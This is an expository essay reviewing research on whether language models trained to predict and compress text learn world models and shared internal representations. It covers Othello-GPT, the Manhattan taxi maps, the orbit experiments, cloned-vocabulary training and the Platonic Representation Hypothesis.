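In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, quoted in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*, Ilya Sutskever illustrated the argument with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer. Sutskever said that predicting the name requires weighing the clues, the characters and their intentions, so a model that predicts it better must understand the plot better. This doesn't strictly follow, since a model could also beat chance by learning that the murderer in such novels is usually the character nobody suspected. But a model that can follow the clues will predict better than one that knows only the genre's conventions.

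Branwen traces the same idea through training. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character, since each character is a byte with 256 possible values. Learning letter frequencies and spaces reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3, and at around 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains are very small. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that picks "he" or "she" at random needs one extra bit for the 73 characters, or 0.014 bits per character. Branwen estimated that lapses over longer stretches, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, come to less than ten-thousandths of a bit. Branwen concluded that "the last bits are deepest", and put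 human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits ahead of the models of the time.

Chinchilla 70B has since passed that mark on one text. Delétang and colleagues found that it compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. The comparison is loose because the file contains a lot of repetitive markup and the model's training data included Wikipedia. Still, the result reveals a problem with Branwen's suggestion that a model with human-level loss would have to understand everything. A model can make up for missing inferences that any reader would make by predicting names, dates and quotations that no human reader would remember.

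### Whether so small a reward still shapes the model

Suppose a model can make one inference in every 2,000 characters of text, and each inference saves 3 bits, the amount saved by going from treating eight words as equally likely to being sure of the right one. These inferences then reduce the model's loss by 3/2,000 = 0.0015 bits per character. If its total loss is 0.75 bits per character, that is 0.2% of the total. In Sutskever's example of identifying the murderer in a novel, choosing correctly among eight equally likely suspects also saves 3 bits, but over 500,000 characters that is only 0.000006 bits per character.

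Training can pick up a reward this small if it is consistent. Where the text is truly unpredictable, the adjustments to the weights point in different directions and mostly cancel over many examples, while the adjustments from a missed inference keep pointing the same way. The smaller the reward, the more examples a model needs to distinguish it from the noise, and that number could be too large. Branwen considered the possibility that learning logical reasoning would take more text than exists, or that a model would keep absorbing facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. *larger language models may disappoint you* describes a more awkward case, in which most of the abilities people care about depend on a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need a vastly larger test set to detect it.

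Over a training set of a trillion characters, though, a saving of 0.0015 bits per character adds up to 1.5 billion bits. Suppose these inferences fall into 10,000 equally common kinds, so that each kind saves 150,000 bits. That is too little to justify giving each kind its own copy of a million-bit module like the one in the arithmetic example, but enough to justify a 50,000-bit adapter to a module that all 10,000 share. An ideal compressor would therefore share the module because each kind saves so little. Gradient descent doesn't compare these totals, so a network may or may not learn the shared module.

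GPT-3 is some evidence that models in real training learn abilities that reduce their loss only slightly. OpenAI trained it only to predict text, and it could do some arithmetic, translate, and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Arithmetic and anagrams can't have contributed much to its loss on web pages. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) offers an intuitive theory of why models keep improving as they grow. It proposes that natural datasets contain ever rarer features, whose frequencies follow a power law, and that deep networks are very general learners of such structure. On this view, no reduction in loss is too small to matter, but each further reduction takes more resources. A rare feature may just as easily be an obscure fact as a form of reasoning, so a falling loss alone doesn't show which a model has learned.

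### Compression as a measure of intelligence

Some researchers have gone further and treated compression as a measure of intelligence. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal predictor that averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of *k* bits a weight of 2 to the power −*k*. For any text *x* and any predicting program *q*, the code lengths satisfy

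L_Solomonoff(*x*) ≤ L_*q*(*x*) + length of *q*

If some 1,000-bit program predicts a text well, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 1,000 bits more than that program to encode the text, however long the text is. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but Solomonoff's predictor gives a precise sense in which the best general predictor favours short descriptions.

Others turned the idea into tests. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo proposed grading the questions in an intelligence test by the complexity of the shortest pattern that explains them. Matt Mahoney argued in 1999 that text compression could replace conversation as a test for artificial intelligence, since a program that predicted dialogue as well as people do could also hold a conversation. Since 2006 Marcus Hutter has offered a prize, now with a fund of 500,000 euros, for compressing part of Wikipedia. Entries are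 judged on the combined size of the compressed file and the decompression program, so an entrant cannot win by storing the text in the program.

The best-known experimental support came in 2023, when Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, found that Chinchilla compressed image patches better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. In the paper's detailed results, the images shrank to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, a little worse than the headline figures but still better than both formats. Much of this success came from adapting to unfamiliar data while reading it. Chinchilla received 2,048 bytes at a time, which for images meant a patch of 32 by 64 grey pixels, and its predictions improved as it read further into each piece. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia well but expanded the images to about twice their original size. Chinchilla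 had evidently learned, mostly from text, some general ways of spotting and continuing patterns. This transfer is remarkable, but a model can continue a gradient of grey without knowing what the photograph shows.

As with Llama 2 on Wikipedia, the advantage disappears once the model's size is counted. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so using it to compress one gigabyte of images gives a total of 14,048% of the original size. Later methods for encoding networks reduce this overhead but don't remove it. If Chinchilla needed only the one bit per parameter that Qiu and colleagues reached with requential coding, it would still take up just under 9 gigabytes, far too much to beat gzip on one gigabyte of images under the Hutter Prize rules.

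### A world model or a collection of shortcuts

A world model is an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the text describes, which a network can use for more than one task. For records of chess games, it would represent the positions of the pieces and how each move changes them. A network can lower its loss by learning such a model or by learning a collection of shortcuts, such as "after this opening, a knight usually goes there", each of which works in some contexts without representing the position.

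*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a network has a world model if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In the strong sense, the network must also represent that state coherently and use the representation to produce its output and to generalize to new situations. The evidence on large language models mostly concerns the weak sense. For example, *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark showing that researchers can use simple linear formulas to decode geographical locations and dates from the activations of Llama 2.

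In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. In Othello, a new disc flips every line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips something. Predicting legal moves therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. The trained network's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

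The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the activations. The best ones misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. Since a probe may find information that the network never uses, they also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves then contained 0.12 errors on average for the altered board, compared with the 2.68 expected if the network did not use this representation. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

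*Emergent World Representations* had needed nonlinear probes, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes are enough if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy. These results do not imply that a network can form such a model of anything it reads about. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but points out that reasoning well with one acquired model is different from being able to acquire another.

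### A map of Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, whatever the state of the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

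"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are possible after only one of them. The paper applies these tests to transformers trained to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

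| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same continuations after two routes to the same state | 10% | 50% |
| Finds continuations that tell two states apart | 20% | 100% |
| Valid rides when 10% of turns are hostile detours | 6% | 100% |

The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time on ordinary rides, but it did very badly on detours. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the rides of the network trained on random walks, and even that map contained impossible streets and flyovers. When they used correct rides with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that these networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

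For the random-walk network, that conclusion now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a highly faithful map in its activations. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the network finished the ride from there. They also activated the representation of one intersection at a time and fed the network a move. The representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

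The network was weak at tracking its position. Its representations of some 4,500 intersections overlap in a space with far fewer dimensions. On long rides unlike those in training, the signal for the current intersection can become weaker than the signal for another, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal restored much of its performance. The same problem explains the poor result on the test of routes that lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of these routes and decoded the correct intersection from both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

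The network trained on random walks can therefore still be credited with a map, but the one trained on shortest routes did much worse on the strict tests. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games passed, while one trained on tournament games failed. The tournament set was also far smaller, with about 140,000 games, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that a network learns only as much of the world's structure as its training data require. Ordinary text is probably closer to tournament games than to random ones, since people mostly write about what usually happens. The 2024 study also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

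### Orbits without gravity

A network can also learn an accurate model of its data that does not transfer to other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance, *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsensical. One contained the cosine of a cosine of a mass and ignored distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model given the true masses, positions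 and velocities.

The 2025 study found something similar in Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves and then had to predict the board often predicted a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. They had recovered only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. The transformer trained on Othello games did no better than an untrained one on the study's measures of whether a network generalizes according to the true board.

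Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the data encoded positions. Each coordinate had been one of 7,000 arbitrary tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places, which it never did well. With continuous coordinates, and some noise added during training to keep errors from accumulating, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. Linear probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. The network represented the force accurately, at 99.9%, only when Liu and colleagues restricted it to the last two positions.

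The network with the longer context predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Every orbit in this simplified dataset is an ellipse, so Kepler's geometry is enough for prediction. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from the last bits, because lower loss favoured a description that applies only to orbits over a law that also covers falling apples and tides. By the same reasoning as in joint compression, Newton's law should be more useful to a compressor if the dataset also included apples and tides. The case for world models therefore depends on the variety of the data at least as much as on the last bits of loss.

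### The choice of what to encode

One philosophical objection is that a compressor needs something to compress. *Compression Presupposes Its Object* sets out this objection well, although the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay because its author had used AI to polish it. The theorems about compression apply to a given text, set of models or reference computer, and do not determine which to use. Much of intelligence lies in deciding what to describe and in what terms. In a well-known story, the schoolboy Gauss had to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and noticed that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101. The resulting formula, *n*(*n* + 1)/2, is a short description, but the exercise did not include the idea of pairing the numbers. Hutter's own ideal agent, AIXI, has a planner that selects actions as well as a compressor that predicts their results.

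The objection succeeds against the claim that intelligence is nothing but compression, but it is weaker against the explanation of language models. Developers have already decided what the model should encode, namely its training text, and the essay grants that modelling a given system is compression. Introducing a new concept can also be the best way to compress old data. A search for the shortest code for a long table of sums would favor Gauss's formula, even though the table contains nothing about pairing numbers. Text also contains many records of people choosing problems and inventing terms for them, so representing how they do this can help a model predict it.

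The choice of what to encode still matters in practice. Changing the format of the coordinates changed what the network learned about orbits, and changing the order of moves and positions had a similar effect in the chess experiment on epiplexity. If training on text produces widely shared structure, that is partly a result of how people selected the text and its format.

### Using one world model for several tasks

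Prediction therefore does not guarantee a world model, but a network that has one should be able to use it for tasks other than the one it was trained on. The 2025 Othello experiments support this. The networks whose generalizations depended more on the state of the board also did better when fine-tuned to answer new questions about it, such as which colour had more discs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that prediction over diverse text may produce a mixture of predictive models, which leaves open how much those models have in common.

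*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single transformers on pairs of Othello-like games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a line, and in another it removes the discs instead of flipping them. The study identified directions in the activations that represented facts such as "the disc on C3 is mine" in the classic game. Edits along these directions changed the networks' representation of the board in the variant games nearly as well as edits along directions fitted to the variants. Within each network, the two games shared a representation of the board where they agreed and diverged where their rules conflicted.

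In another pair of games, the rules were identical but the second game used scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two games were no more alike than random ones, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. When the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other, using a separate rotation for each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. The network had learned the same structure for both games but represented it along different directions. However, the researchers computed the rotations afterwards, so the close fit is not evidence that the network itself uses one copy of the structure for both games.

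## Shared and duplicated representations: whether training finds the shorter description

The Othello network that learned one game under two sets of square names could have used one copy of the board's structure or two. The same uncertainty applies to any fact that appears in text in more than one form. For example, the fact that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya appears in Swahili as "Nairobi ni mji mkuu wa Kenya", and a network that learns from both English and Swahili could store it in several ways.

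If the network has a shared representation, it stores one copy of the fact that Nairobi is Kenya's capital and uses it to answer in both English and Swahili. If a developer retrained it on English text in which Mombasa is the capital, its Swahili answer would also change to Mombasa. If the network has duplicate representations, it stores the fact separately for each language, and its Swahili answer would still be Nairobi after the same retraining.

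Separate copies can occupy the same neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many of them, which researchers call superposition. The English and Swahili copies might then use mostly the same neurons and still be separate, and a researcher who checked only which neurons were active would mistake them for one representation. If the patterns interfere, they are entangled, and changing one disturbs the other. Retraining on Mombasa in English might then change the Swahili answer to an unrelated town. The Manhattan network trained on random walks showed mild entanglement when it confused intersections on long rides.

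An ideal compressor would store the fact once, and the argument from compression assumes that ordinary training comes near this solution.

### The same English in eight vocabularies

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested that assumption under the hardest conditions they could devise. They call it "compartmentalization" when a network treats several forms of the same content as partly or wholly distinct, and so learns the same structure up to once per form. The network then learns each form only from that form's share of the training text, and the copies have to share the network's limited space.

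To get forms with exactly the same content, they cloned the vocabulary. Their tokenizer has 16,384 tokens, so each token's number is 16,384 higher in the second form, 32,768 higher in the third, and so on. A text in the second form is the same English text in a simple cipher. The network receives no labels linking corresponding tokens, and it starts with unrelated random values for "apple" in each form. They kept the total amount of text the same and divided it equally among the forms.

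Howe and Wingate trained networks of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to eight forms. The main runs used about 131 billion tokens of web text, at least six times the most efficient amount for the largest network and thousands of times that amount for the smallest. They compared how many training steps a network needed to reach the same loss as one that saw a single form. With eight forms, a network of 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach one level of loss. If the network shared everything it learned across forms, it would need close to the same number of steps as the single-form network. If it learned each form separately from an eighth of the text, it would need up to about eight times as many, or more once it ran out of capacity.

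The final loss also rose with the number of forms at every network size. One of the smaller networks, with 14.7 million parameters, reached 5.67 bits per token on a single form. Two forms added 0.22 bits and four added 0.45. Each form needs its own tables of values for its tokens, so the networks with more forms had more parameters but still did worse. The eight-form version had 73.4 million parameters, but only 6.3 million were in the layers between the tables, the same number as with one form. Any common structure would have to be in those layers, and the forms had to share their limited capacity.

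In a further test, the network learned its original English less efficiently when the second vocabulary contained English or Russian, but not when it contained random tokens. The network apparently used capacity for any data with structure to learn, and it did not represent the cloned English as having the same structure as the original.

### A solution that training does not reach

Howe and Wingate ruled out the possibility that the failure occurs because these networks cannot share representations between forms. They gave each token the same initial embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input) in every form, then let the copies drift apart during training. The disadvantage disappeared, and the networks learned as fast as those with one form. They also took a network that had finished training on a single form, duplicated its token tables for two, four or eight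 forms, and trained it for another 20,000 steps, 2% of the original number. It returned to its original loss in every form.

The shared solution therefore fits into the network, predicts better, and survives further training, but gradient descent doesn't reach it from an ordinary random start. The same thing happened with the transformers that failed to learn parity, but here the task was ordinary text prediction, and changing the starting values was enough to fix the problem.

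Howe and Wingate replaced part of the training data with translations, sequences that gave the same text in two different forms. The networks quickly learned to translate almost perfectly. Surprisingly, for most numbers of forms, their predictions of ordinary text did not improve, and some got slightly worse. A network can translate by looking up each token's counterpart, and this lookup need not be connected to how it predicts the next token.

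With eight forms, translations helped only above a threshold. A training mix with 6% translations was enough for the network with about 1 billion parameters to learn to translate, but its extra loss on ordinary text stayed at 0.5 to 0.6 bits per token until translations made up half of the data, when the extra loss fell to about 0.3. With two forms, more translation data raised the extra loss from 0.22 to 0.35 bits.

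Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, made almost no difference when the data included no translations. When three quarters of the data was translations, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold from eight forms to six, but had no effect with five. Even then, it isn't clear that the representations merged, because the loss with six forms fell sharply but the middle layers' activations for the same text in different forms did not become clearly more similar.

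The most direct remedy was a contrastive objective. It rewards the network when its middle-layer representation of a text in one form is closer to that of the same text in another form than to those of 31 other texts. The table gives the results for the 14.7-million-parameter network, including the extra loss over a single form in bits per token.

| Forms | Extra loss, ordinary training | Extra loss, contrastive objective | Gap closed |
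|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | none |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 84% |

The failure with two forms was partly due to the settings. When Howe and Wingate raised the number of comparison texts to 512, the objective closed about 43% of that gap, but no setting closed it completely.

They have no explanation for why unification is easier with more forms. The pattern resembles the arithmetic example, in which a general module shortened the total description only if at least seven domains used it. But an ideal compressor would share even between two cloned vocabularies, because doing so lowers the loss. The threshold seems to come from how networks learn, not from code length.

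These experiments have serious limits. The networks read only 64 tokens at a time, most settings had a single training run, and the contrastive objective was tried at only one size. More importantly, cloning the vocabulary removes every clue that two forms are related. In real text, "Nairobi" and "Kenya" are spelled the same in English and Swahili, and numerals, loanwords and computer code appear in both. A network could use these shared tokens as anchors, much as the copied embeddings gave the cloned forms a common starting point.

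### English, Chinese and invented biographies

Cloning also provides a baseline for measuring sharing in natural data. Howe and Wingate compared three networks of the same design, one trained on a single form, one on two forms with a common vocabulary, and one on two forms with separate vocabularies. The network with a common vocabulary shares a great deal if it does about as well as the one trained on a single form, and little if it does no better than the one with separate vocabularies.

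Howe and Wingate applied this to English and Chinese Wikipedia, using 767 million tokens of each and networks of 87 to 620 million parameters. The network with a common vocabulary was much closer to the one with separate vocabularies, and its small advantage shrank during training. At this scale, the networks seem to have compartmentalized the two languages almost entirely. However, the training was short, especially for the larger networks, and English and Chinese share few tokens because their scripts differ. Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger multilingual models.

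Their other study used facts about 15,000 invented people. Each fact appeared in biographies and in question-and-answer pairs, with ten phrasings in each format. A 35-million-parameter network that saw only biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in a biography. Adding question-and-answer pairs in a separate vocabulary lowered this to 51.5%, as expected if the formats competed for space. When the two formats shared a vocabulary, the figure was only 18.8%. All the networks that saw the questions answered nearly all of them correctly.

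Common tokens therefore made things worse in this case. The network could have stored each fact once and used it in both formats, but the question-and-answer pairs crowded out the biographies. This is closer to entanglement than to sharing. However, the experiment deliberately filled the network to capacity, and a network with spare capacity might not have this problem.

### Fractured and entangled representations

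In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a representation fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that both problems are common in networks trained by gradient descent. They compare fractured and entangled networks to "spaghetti code", in which a programmer has pasted slightly different versions of one routine into many files. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one piece for each concept and keeps separate concepts apart.

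Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first is from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. They rearranged the skull's network into layers without changing what it computed, then trained a second network with the same layered design by gradient descent to draw the same picture, and the two outputs look identical.

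Because the input is a position in the picture, each neuron's output can be displayed as an image. In the evolved network from Picbreeder, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork, with symmetry only at the output. Changing single weights confirmed the difference: some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while those in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network might have the same structure along other directions, as in the Othello case, but found no sign of it in the directions they examined.

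They attribute the difference partly to the order of learning. Picbreeder's users found symmetric shapes long before they found a skull, so the skull inherited the symmetry. Language models are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before they have a general method to reuse. Gradient descent itself may not be the cause, since Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when researchers gave it a fixed picture as a target.

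Most of the evidence for duplicated representations in language models comes from inconsistent answers. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly but always said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but made mistakes when asked to do the same with words. Studies of networks' internal workings also suggest duplication. One analysis of an Othello network found many narrow rules for updating the board, each tied to particular squares. Research on Anthropic's Claude found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule about sums of numbers near 40 and 50.

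There are good reasons not to extend the skull result to language models. The skull network learned only one picture, and the training loss does not include the length of the model, so a network that draws the two halves separately gets the same score as one that draws them together. A language model sees arithmetic in millions of contexts, where a general method could save bits. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might lead to what they call "holistic unification", and suggest training a network on two, four or eight skulls, but they have not done the experiment.

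The inconsistent answers are also ambiguous. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake with animals, but it could have learned either a general method of adding or more special cases. GPT-4o's trouble with words might arise because the instruction conflicts with its tendency to write grammatical sentences, since changing "I" to "you" makes "am" ungrammatical. A single routine for replacing items would fail in the same way if grammar overrode it. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition results from fracture and entanglement, but packing many features into few neurons can be an efficient way to use a small network, so superposition alone isn't evidence of duplication.

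### Why separate networks might come to agree

The strongest case that training finds common structure comes from comparing networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things, because the hypothesis treats images and texts as different shadows of one world.

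"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves fewer possibilities. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, the argument relies on a bias towards simple solutions, due to weight decay or to gradient descent itself, because a large network could also express needlessly complicated ones.

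The argument from tasks depends on which tasks a network learns. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) presents a theoretical result that convergence requires tasks which together cover the underlying structure of the data. It also suggests that limiting a network's activity could encourage convergence by removing what the tasks don't need. But even a demanding set of tasks doesn't force a network to share representations, because a network with a separate module for each task can also perform them all. Only the preference for simplicity favors sharing over separate modules, and in the cloned-vocabulary experiments that preference was too weak.

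Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision models and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten other images whose representations in the vision model were closest to the image's, and the ten other captions whose representations in the language model were closest to the caption's. The score is the average fraction of images in the first list whose captions are in the second. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, by chance.

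The score rose roughly in line with how well the language models compressed text, measured in bits per byte, even though these models had never seen an image. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks also had more similar representations than those that did badly. But the highest agreement between vision and language was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. Captions also omit much of what an image contains, and agreement improved with longer captions.

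However, two networks can agree with each other even if neither shares representations between languages. Both could store English and Swahili separately and still agree perfectly about which English sentences are similar. Convergence even gives a reason to expect the separate copies to look alike. If two networks independently arrive at the same structure because they learn from the same world, two parts of one network could do the same with English and Swahili. The network would have learned the same structure twice, and a simple rotation might turn one copy into the other. Evidence of convergence therefore shows that training tends to find similar structure, but not how many times a single network stores it.

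### The re-tests of 2026

Later work has narrowed the claim of convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can appear more alike than they are. Measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations give higher scores to wider networks, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, which favours deeper models because more layers give more chances of a good match.

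Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the images and recording the best match each time. They took a value τ that such shuffled scores rarely exceed, and converted the real score *s* into

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below zero counted as zero. If the real score is 0.5 and shuffled pairs rarely exceed 0.4, the calibrated score is only about 0.17.

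Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a standard global measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for a nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They see this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

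Researchers still disagree about whether global agreement disappears. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each representation by the shortest network and counted how many connections two models shared. After calibration, this global measure also rose with model size. The agreement weakened considerably when the distances also had to match. Under a fairly strict rule, which reduced the weight of a match to about 0.39 when the distances differed by 10%, only 35% to 39% of the agreement remained.

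But the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links made up about 88% of those that models shared, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also criticize the calibration that Gröger and colleagues used. The best match expected by chance improves with model size, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the global measure still rose with size. They consider global convergence an open question.

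In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that networks represent an object as a sum of its attributes, which could explain why neighbours match better than distances. Two models might both represent Nairobi as a city, a capital and a place in Africa, but give these attributes different weights. They would then agree on which words are similar but not on how similar they are. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about frequent words than about rare ones. Their results fit an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the error.

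That finding complicates the argument from compression. An ideal compressor gains the most from shared machinery in rare domains. But if the representations of rare things are also the noisiest, they may be harder for a network to match to a structure it already has.

Agreement may also be limited to the early stages of processing. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. On a global measure from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but compute their answers differently.

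The paper's own checks make this hard to accept as it stands. Similarity was 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones, so the high similarity before the decision could come from the transformer design rather than from training. A nearest-neighbour comparison also gave a higher score for untrained networks, 0.592 against 0.435. Elsewhere the paper reports a similarity of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. Two untrained networks that read the same prompts may well rank the same ones as similar, since prompts that share many words produce similar activations. Shared wording can't explain agreement between images and captions in the same way, so comparisons between the two are better evidence of learned structure.

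Mathematics was the exception in Usama and Chang's results. Models were more alike on the math problems that most of them solved, with a similarity of 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones, whereas in the other subjects they were most alike on the problems that most of them got wrong. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must use similar ones. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it. If it is right, training should find common structure most reliably where few solutions work, as Huh and colleagues would also predict.

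### How completely training finds the shared code

Training does not always find the shortest code. In the cloned-vocabulary experiments, even after long training, networks of up to about 1 billion parameters did not find an available shared solution that predicted better. It is more plausible that training finds part of the shared structure when the forms have enough in common for the network to connect them. Copying the initial embeddings provided such a connection artificially, and names, numerals and quotations may provide one in ordinary text. Having many forms also seems to help, and learning one form thoroughly before training on the next may help too.

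Larger models evidently share more than these small ones, but not everything. Howe and Wingate cite a 2024 study by Ifergan and colleagues in which models of about 7 billion parameters knew more than three times as many facts in at least one language as in the average language. In 2025, Goldman and colleagues found that leading models, when answering without extended reasoning, consistently failed to recall facts in one language if Wikipedia covered them only in another. Neither result should have occurred if the models had stored each fact once and could recall it equally well in every language.

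These failures could also occur if each fact were stored only once. Calderon and colleagues found in 2026 that leading models could complete many facts in a passage resembling Wikipedia but could not give them in answer to a question. Similarly, a model may store the fact about Nairobi once and retrieve it reliably from English but poorly from Swahili. The representation would then be shared, and a little Swahili training might be enough to improve retrieval. If the model had no Swahili copy and could not use the English one, it would have to learn the fact again. A recall test cannot distinguish these two cases, so researchers would need to retrain the model or intervene in its activations.

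Incomplete sharing also means that correlated benchmark scores may not reflect shared representations. The cloned forms are statistically identical and receive equal amounts of text, so a larger network that predicts one of them better will predict the others better too, even if it learns each separately. English and Swahili scores could likewise rise together across models simply because the better models have more parameters and more training text in both languages. A developer who retrained such a model in one language might then barely change its performance in the other.

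## The near-linear relation between compression and benchmark scores

If learning to compress text produces the abilities that benchmarks test, base models that compress better should also score higher. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits per character fell. This is good evidence that compression and ability go together, but much weaker evidence that one produces the other or that the abilities share a single internal structure.

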